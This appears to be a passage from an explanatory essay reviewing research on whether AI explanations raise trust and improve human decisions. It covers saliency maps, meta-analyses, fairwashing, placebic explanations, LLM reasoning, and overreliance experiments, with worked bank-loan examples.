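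In an extreme example from Rudin, the saliency maps for a picture of a dog highlighted much the same areas as evidence for a husky and as evidence for a flute. A map can also be so broad that it covers the right anatomy by accident. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns that such maps may look reassuring even when the decision depends on a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) calls the result an "illusion of interpretability" that may increase misplaced trust.

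Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mostly to images, because a doctor can interpret an entry in a health record but not a single pixel. If an explanation names a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. The doctor may also learn that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and so disregard its output. This is a good answer for many medical records and for the loan files.

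However, people can't always tell whether a model used a feature well just because the feature is meaningful to them. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A doctor who knew this could see that the network might predict deaths under normal care quite well and still be dangerous to use for deciding who needed intensive care. Without knowing about the extra treatment, someone could understand the explanation perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

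Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that to gain trust from an explanation, a person needs some prior idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. A layperson may have none, however simple the model is. Experts who reject every unfamiliar reason will lose the benefit of a model that has discovered something new. If they instead accept such reasons because the model is usually right, they are relying on its track record, and the explanation adds little.

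The best defence is probably that explanations are more useful for finding faults than for confirming that a system is good. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* treats them this way. Researchers should worry if a map repeatedly highlights the borders of scans, but a map that highlights a plausible part of a tumour gives them only a hypothesis to test. Suppose 20 out of 100 X-ray models use a shortcut, and maps highlight something outside the lungs for half of these and for none of the sound models. An odd map then proves that a model is faulty. A plausible map leaves 80 sound models and 10 faulty ones, so it lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to about 11%.

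Ghassemi's objection is compatible with this use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article about a talk she gave, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and rerun the model to test a suspicion, while a loan applicant has only one letter. Ploug and Holm (2025) similarly argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability do not serve the interests of patients. Applicants can still recognise some bad reasons in a letter, such as their religion or a debt that belongs to someone else.

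Jacovi, Miller and colleagues suggest a way to test whether people's trust is warranted. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. The people must have something to lose, because asking whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust. The second bank could run this test by giving explanations to only one of two groups of officers, then replacing its network with a much less accurate one. If trust fell further among the officers with explanations, the explanations would have helped them notice the change. If their trust stayed higher than the other group's, the explanations would be sustaining unwarranted trust, as the charming program's good manners did.

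## Whether explanations raise trust

Many experiments test only whether people trust a system more when they see an explanation. On average they do, but only slightly, and the results vary widely between studies. Text that explains nothing sometimes has the same effect as a real explanation.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. People try a system or a mock-up of one, then rate statements about it, often on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, used statements such as "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable." Other researchers ask whether people would be willing to use the system or let an organisation use it.

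Trust ratings measure how much people trust a system, but not whether it deserves that trust. Suppose the second bank's loan officers rate their trust in the network at 3.0 without explanations and 4.2 with them. The increase is welcome if the network is right about 95% of borrowers but dangerous if it is right about 60%, and the ratings would be the same in both cases. Comparing the ratings with the network's accuracy is only partly helpful, because nobody knows whether 90% accuracy warrants a rating of 3.8 or 4.4.

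People's answers about trust may also differ from their behavior, so *Improving understanding and trust in AI* measured trust by whether participants relied on the system. Counterfactual explanations with intervals increased reliance compared with no explanation, while those with single values had no significant effect. The effect of intervals disappeared when the researchers hid important features of the cases. Earlier studies of counterfactual explanations, which typically used questionnaires, had also produced mixed results.

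### A weak correlation across 90 studies

Atf and Lewis carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Across 90 studies, they found a correlation of about 0.19 to 0.20 between explainability and trust (the paper's own figures differ slightly). A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other:

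0.20² = 0.04

Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the differences in trust. Suppose we split people into two equal groups by how explainable their system was. If explainability and trust both follow a bell curve, about 56 out of 100 people in the upper half will have above-average trust, compared with 44 in the lower half. This correlation is weak on the paper's own scale, although the abstract calls it "moderate".

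The average also hides large differences between the studies. Meta-analysts measure these with a statistic called I²:

I² = (Q − df) ÷ Q

*Q* measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and *df*, the number of results minus one, is the scatter expected from chance alone. I² is the share of *Q* that exceeds *df*, and Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%. If each of the 90 studies contributed one result, *Q* was about 405, compared with about 89 expected from chance. Most of the scatter therefore comes from real differences, perhaps in the systems, explanations, people or questionnaires, so a bank that adds explanations to its software cannot assume it will get the average result.

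A correlation between explanations and trust does not show that explanations cause trust. Doctors who already like AI may find its explanations clearer, and a system that works well may seem both more understandable and more trustworthy. Only experiments that assign explanations at random can rule out these possibilities.

### Loan officers, doctors and 107 experiments

In Sunny's experiment, participants played a game about approving loans. Each participant was in one of four explanation conditions and worked with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Mean trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of important features, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation and 4.22 when participants could question the system.

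This looks like a large effect, but only 15 people took part, fewer than four per condition on average. Sunny reports that the differences are statistically significant. But if each person is counted once, the published means and spreads give a probability of about 0.1 that chance alone would produce differences this large, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis presumably counted each participant more than once. Sunny rightly calls the results exploratory. Participants were also more willing to accept the worse model if they could follow or challenge its reasoning, which should worry a bank.

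Studies of doctors are somewhat larger but no more consistent. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians’ trust. Trust rose in five, did not change significantly in three, and rose or fell in two, depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had just two participants. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use AI, but this is a correlation and has the weakness described above.

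Trust scores may be a poor measure of an explanation's value. In one study in the review, 223 doctors examined X-rays with or without marks showing the relevant area. The marks improved the diagnoses of doctors who were not radiologists, but had little or no effect on anyone's trust.

The newest synthesis, *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), is broader and reviews 107 experiments without calculating an average effect. Many found that explanations raised trust. One found only an indirect effect, which depended on how good people thought the explanation was and how transparent the system seemed. Others found that explanations had no effect on trust or lowered it, especially when the system's accuracy was low or medium. Lower trust may be the right response to an inaccurate system, so these results do not necessarily count against explanations.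 Many of the experiments used mock-ups or hypothetical scenarios instead of working AI. This makes the groups easier to compare, but participants can't get to know a real system's successes and failures.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a November 2026 experiment, found that adding text from a language model to explanatory charts raised people's trust as well as their sense of understanding. Someone whose rating of their own understanding rose by one point tended to rate their trust about 0.7 points higher, which suggests that explanations raise trust by making people feel they understand. But both ratings came from the same people, so a generally good impression may have raised both. If the feeling of understanding does produce the trust, that trust is poorly founded, because people who feel they understand a model often cannot predict what it will do.

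### Explanations that lower trust

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, found that more explanation can be worse than less. The experiment was run in an online course where students graded one another's essays. According to the marketing research service WARC, 103 students took part, and each essay received both an average peer grade and a computed grade that corrected for bias. Some students saw only their grade. Others also read a paragraph explaining that the algorithm adjusted for easy and harsh graders. A third group got the paragraph, the raw peer grades and the adjustments that led to the final grade.

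The explanation did not affect trust among students who received the grade they had expected. Students who received a lower grade than expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. Adding the raw grades and adjustments to the explanation removed this benefit. Disappointed students may have found more to object to in the numbers, such as a generous grade that the algorithm had reduced. The Living Library, an online digest, reports that a professor named Nass had corrected his students' marks in a similar way. When he emailed the class a full explanation of his algorithm, he got more complaints, some of them angrier than before.

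Another problem is that Kizilcec's questionnaire had no direct question about trust in the algorithm. Students answered questions about how well they understood the calculation of their grade, how fair and how accurate the process was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. An explanation could therefore raise the combined score just by improving the answer about understanding. The result is still relevant to banks, because a refused applicant has also had an unwelcome surprise.

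People can lose trust in a good system because its explanations look odd. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classification experiment. Participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of how accurate it had been while they used it. If a model uses patterns people would not think of, a correct explanation might therefore make them distrust it even when it works.

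Trust can also fall because an explanation exposes a real fault. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Its rules used race and gender, and when law students saw them, only 9.1% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

### Explanations built to mislead

The bail experiment tested whether a different explanation could win back trust that the model did not deserve. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then designed the model to use race and gender and ignore the other two. It was 83% accurate on new cases.

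They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated the model. Fidelity, a standard measure of such rules, is the share of cases in which they give the same answer as the model. All three sets had a fidelity above 97%, so they differed mainly in which facts they mentioned. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitations.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
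|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row. Leaving race and gender out of the explanation was enough to make most students trust the model, and their written comments confirm that they checked for this. The experiment was small, with about ten people in each group, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's "domain experts" were students. But the gap between 10% and 88% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

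Such imitations work because facts about people are related. Suppose the second bank's network refuses all members of one religion, who all live in a postcode where nobody else lives. The rule "refuse anyone from this postcode" would match all these refusals without mentioning religion. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can mislead this way even with perfect fidelity. An auditor who checks only whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs would therefore miss the problem.

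They also let six other law students question the model through an interactive program, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them then trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense, because someone who can choose the questions is harder to mislead than someone who is given a finished explanation.

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave that name to this kind of deception, which promotes the false impression that a model respects an ethical value such as fairness. Their program, LaundryML, searches many short lists of rules for one that closely imitates an unfair model but is considerably less unfair by a chosen measure. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a bank, and its network approves 70% of the men and 40% of the women. A list of rules might differ from the network on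 only 5% of each group, refusing men the network approved and approving women it refused. The list would agree with the network in 95% of cases, but its approval rates would be 65% and 45%, so the gap would shrink from 30 points to 20. Aïvodji and colleagues found lists like this for models trained on real data. The bail experiment adds evidence that people may believe such lists.

Fairwashing can be done with true statements. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without justification and hides this by choosing a different explanation. If a rejected applicant would have been approved with either a higher income or membership of the favoured group, the bank can truthfully mention only the income. The applicant then loses the chance to contest the discrimination. The Court of Justice accepted counterfactual explanations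 but gave no rule for choosing among them, which leaves room for such selective explanations.

### Honest explanations that mislead

A dark pattern is a design feature that manipulates users against their own interests. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could turn explanations into dark patterns by combining them with data about users' psychological biases. Companies could also exploit the assumption that a model will stay the same. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an income of €50,000 would be enough for approval, then raise the threshold before the applicant gets a better job.

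Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, point out that explanations can do similar harm when nobody intends it. They call these unexpected effects explainability pitfalls, and their case study is about unwarranted trust in numerical explanations. A letter that puts an applicant's risk at 0.6173 may look more scientific than one that says "fairly high", even if the last three digits mean nothing. The designer may have included them only to be precise.

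Whether an explanation misleads people deliberately or by accident matters for blame and prevention. A regulator can forbid a bank to choose explanations that hide discrimination, and can look for evidence that it did so. That would not help with a pitfall, because nobody intended to deceive. The designers would have to test how people react, and Ehsan and Riedl therefore propose precautions in research, design and the running of organisations.

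### Explanations without content

The bail experiment shows that people react to what an explanation mentions, but other experiments suggest that they sometimes react to the mere presence of a reason. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues approached 120 people at a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real one and 93% with the empty one.

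Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in an app that recommends meals. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information. Thirty people had to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten read placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read about calories, nutritional values and how certain the recommendation was.

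Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the group with placebic explanations and all ten in the group with real ones. Eight people in the placebic group felt they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group with real explanations. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

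These numbers are only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. The placebic text also gave people more than an empty reason. It told them they would get the best result with the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to this promise rather than the empty reason. The group without explanations apparently saw no such promise.

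Some evidence points the other way. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether a song had been a winner or a loser in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the researchers call bogus. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation. Participants tended to stick to their own intuition, perhaps because most people have opinions about songs. People may find a diet app's advice harder to dispute. Explanations without real content evidently raise trust in some settings but not in others.

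Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, which is useful advice whatever the size of the effect. Sunny's game had no placebic condition, so it cannot show whether trust rose because of what people learned or because they received something that looked like a reason.

### Fluent text from language models

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how language models' explanations affect people's confidence in the models' answers. In the study, 301 people read three models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the exam answers for themselves.

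The researchers compared people's confidence with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence thus contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

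In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in the same answers when the explanations were longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study, so high confidence in them is more often justified, but length would still be a poor sign of quality.

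Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct. This suggests that a model's wording should express doubt when its internal confidence is low, which will sometimes lower trust.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested newer kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

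People who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them. The share rose to 64.5% with the model's full chain of thought, and to 66.0% with an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards. With about 200 judgements per group, these differences could be partly due to chance. Palod and colleagues call both kinds of explanation "persuasive but not informative", but their figures only partly support this, since the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75% and of wrong ones from about 53% to 58%.

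A fifth group read arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as the group with no explanation, but the answers they accepted included a smaller share of wrong ones than any other group's.

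## Whether explanations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones

Evidence that explanations raise trust doesn't show that they improve decisions. To test whether they do, researchers give people a task with known answers, show them an AI's advice with or without explanations, and count how often they follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. In several of these experiments, explanations led people to accept more of both the good and the bad advice. Explanations helped people catch mistakes mainly when they made the answer easy to check.

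### How to measure reliance

Suppose the second bank tests its loan officers on 100 old loans. For each loan, the network predicts whether the borrower repaid, and an officer accepts or rejects the answer. The network is right about 80 loans. An officer who rejects a wrong answer makes a correct decision, because there are only two possible answers.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
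|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 8 | 2 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

The officers make six more correct decisions with explanations, so the bank might conclude that explanations help them judge the network. But they now catch only two of its mistakes instead of eight, and they would have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer unread. A short formula shows why:

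Correct decisions = AI's right answers + wrong answers rejected − right answers rejected

This gives 80 + 8 − 16 = 72 without explanations and 80 + 2 − 4 = 78 with them. In both cases, only a third of the rejections were justified. The officers became no better at choosing which answers to reject, and their accuracy rose because they rejected fewer.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong answers that people accept. In the example, overreliance rises from 60% (12 out of 20) to 90%. Underreliance, the opposite error of rejecting right answers, falls from 20% to 5%.

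People whose trust is calibrated should accept most right answers and few wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is a simple behavioural measure of calibration. It cannot be calculated from trust ratings. The gap would be 0 for someone who accepted everything and 100 percentage points for someone who never made a mistake. The officers' gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, so their trust is less well calibrated even though their accuracy has improved.

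### The average effect in 27 articles

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis. The participants worked on classification tasks, and Haag compared the shares of their decisions that were correct. Since some tasks are harder than others, the results are standardised:

Standardised difference = (average with explanations − average without) ÷ standard deviation

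Haag found that people who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had only the advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. If officers were right 75% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, explanations would raise their average to 75.9%, which is less than one extra correct decision in 100. About 54% of the officers with explanations would score above the average of those without, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

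The difference was much larger, at 0.52, when Haag compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI. In the same example, that would be about five extra correct decisions in 100. But this figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanation, so a company should not cite it as the benefit of explanations.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, which arises, for instance, when researchers do not say how they divided people into groups. The difference was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk, but only 0.05, which is not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined only nine articles and found a difference of 0.07, also not significant. Haag combined three times as many, which made the estimate more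 precise but hardly changed it.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02. The participants in these studies were making the decisions themselves, so the results don't show whether counterfactuals help a refused applicant who wants to know what to change.

Haag measured only accuracy, and the average effect on accuracy can be close to zero even when behaviour changes a lot. If explanations lead people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, the two effects can cancel out. Only experiments that report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately can show whether this happens.

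### More agreement with good and bad advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with earlier experiments that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one of them, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an AI that gave explanations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved their results just by agreeing with it more often.

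Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. One group saw the AI's answers and confidence scores. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions.

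People judged the beer reviews correctly 82% of the time without AI, 89% when they saw the AI's answers and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced each answer. People with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but the explanations did not raise their accuracy further. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a member of the research team had written them.

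For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so people learned to rely on the AI less. If so, the improvement came more from seeing the AI fail than from reading its explanations.

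Based on this experiment, a bank should test whether explanations add any benefit beyond a confidence score, which is easier to produce and takes a second to read.

A bad explanation should warn clinicians that a medical AI model may be wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased AI models. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the chest X-rays, which could show that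 a model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density.

On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. That difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat more, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

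This is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to notice a bad reason in a heat map. Someone who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that it gives age too much weight. Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps, and the increase from adding heat maps was not significant.

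### Making people think first

People may also fail to benefit from explanations because they barely read them. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to prevent this with what they call cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures and suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. Some participants saw all this immediately. Others had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

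When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice with an explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Those who had to think first found it 27% of the time, still below the 49% for people without any AI. Having to think first also reduced overreliance, lowering the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%.

However, forced thinking did not significantly improve accuracy over all the pictures. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. They caught more of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its good advice. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the pictures, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from about 72% to 67%.

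The experiment cannot show what the explanations contributed, because nobody received the AI's advice without them. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs that they liked and trusted least. A bank that let its officers choose their favourite design might end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest mistakes. Most of the improvement was among people who enjoy demanding thinking, so forcing everyone to wait may do little for those who most need help.

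### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people rely on AI too much partly because checking it takes effort. Suppose an officer at the second bank considers a wrong decision as bad as 30 minutes of extra work. If the network is wrong about one application in five, accepting its answers unchecked is as bad as 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of extra work per application on average. Assessing the whole file takes 20 minutes, so the officer accepts the answer. The officer would still do so if an explanation took 15 minutes to check, but would use one that exposed every mistake in two minutes, since that is less than six.

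On this view, many experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total, who had to find which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time and highlighted a path to it from the start as its explanation. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

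In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Solving such a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. Further experiments supported the same account. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the explanation was easier to check (a highlighted path takes less effort than written directions such as "left, up, right") and when they earned more money for correct answers.

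These results show that overreliance is not inevitable, but the mazes suited explanations unusually well. Every wrong answer came with a visible error, and a path that reached the exit without crossing a wall proved the answer right. A heat map of an X-ray neither exposes every wrong diagnosis nor proves a correct one.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, argue more generally that explanations help people make better decisions with AI advice only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. They reason that to do better than the AI alone, a person has to reject its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones, which requires evidence about whether each particular answer is right. An account of how the model works may contain no such evidence, even if it is true and easy to understand.

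Finding two numbers whose product is 8,051 could take someone a while, but if an AI answers 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms it. The check works even if the AI gives a false account of how it found the numbers, so an explanation can be useful for verification without being faithful.

A loan forecast, by contrast, cannot be checked in advance. The third bank could faithfully tell an officer that a low income took 11 points off an applicant's score and a missed payment took off 15, but the officer still could not verify that the applicant would fail to repay. If Fok and Weld's thesis is right, explaining such forecasts to the people who use them should help little, which fits the small average effect that Haag found.

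The thesis depends on what counts as verifying an answer. A loan officer who noticed that an explanation mentioned someone else's debt would have good reason to doubt the answer without knowing whether the applicant would repay. If any reason for doubt counts as verification, the thesis is almost trivially true. Counting only direct checks of the answer makes it more interesting but probably too strict, since the debt example contradicts it. The most defensible version may be that explanations help in proportion to how easily people can use them to find errors. The thesis also covers only people who make decisions with an AI's advice, not applicants who want to contest a decision or auditors who look for a fault across thousands of cases.

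### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) calls these details explanations, whether or not they report how the model reached its answer. In the paper's main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For every question, they saw a response attributed to an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers had prepared the responses with real AI products and varied whether they contained explanations and links to sources.

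| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, because Theta gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers. People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

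Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources worked better, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis, because people can look up the answer in a source. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they did not, though this may be because more careful participants clicked more often. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented ones might make a wrong answer look more credible.

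Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one response, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The size of this effect is uncertain because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

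Experts may do better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

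The groups in the second comparison did not receive equally good advice, which may account for some of the apparent benefit of explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues also compared only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong for every group. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, and they found no significant effect. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured the reasoning, so the reasoning itself may have helped somewhat.

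Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with a list of five diagnoses, but apparently not in comparison with a plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain diagnosis, while those who saw the list followed its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time.

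### When the AI is better than its users

The AI was right 50% of the time in Kim's experiment, 75% in Buçinca's, 80% in the maze tasks and at most 84% in Bansal's. Researchers choose such figures partly because they need enough mistakes to study. Many people now use systems that are right far more often than they would be themselves, and the same behaviour can have a very different result with those systems.

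In the example of the second bank, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong answers by 30. If the officers behaved the same way with a network that was right only half the time, explanations would lower their correct decisions from 60 to 52.5 out of 100. With a network that was right 95% of the time, correct decisions would rise from 78 to about 91. Explanations would increase correct decisions only if the network were right more than two thirds of the time, because at two thirds the gain on right answers equals the loss on wrong ones.

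Kim's figures show the same reversal. When Theta was right half the time, people made the most correct decisions with sources alone. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, about 71% of their decisions would have been correct with sources alone and 77% with sources and explanations. Kim and colleagues also point out this possibility. But real users might behave differently with a better model, since they would see it fail less often.

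When an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will tend to improve their accuracy. A friendly tone or a placebic explanation could have this effect. A hospital that finds its doctors more accurate with explanations should also check whether they catch more of the AI's mistakes and whether they do better than the AI alone. In Spitzer's study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

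If officers cannot tell which answers are wrong, the bank will make fewer mistakes by accepting all of them. That alone does not justify removing people from the decision, because average accuracy counts every mistake equally and describes the system only as it was during the test. Jabbour's biased models were systematically wrong, and a similar fault in a trusted system could repeatedly harm the same group of patients. Doctors who had learned to accept every answer would be less likely to notice it.

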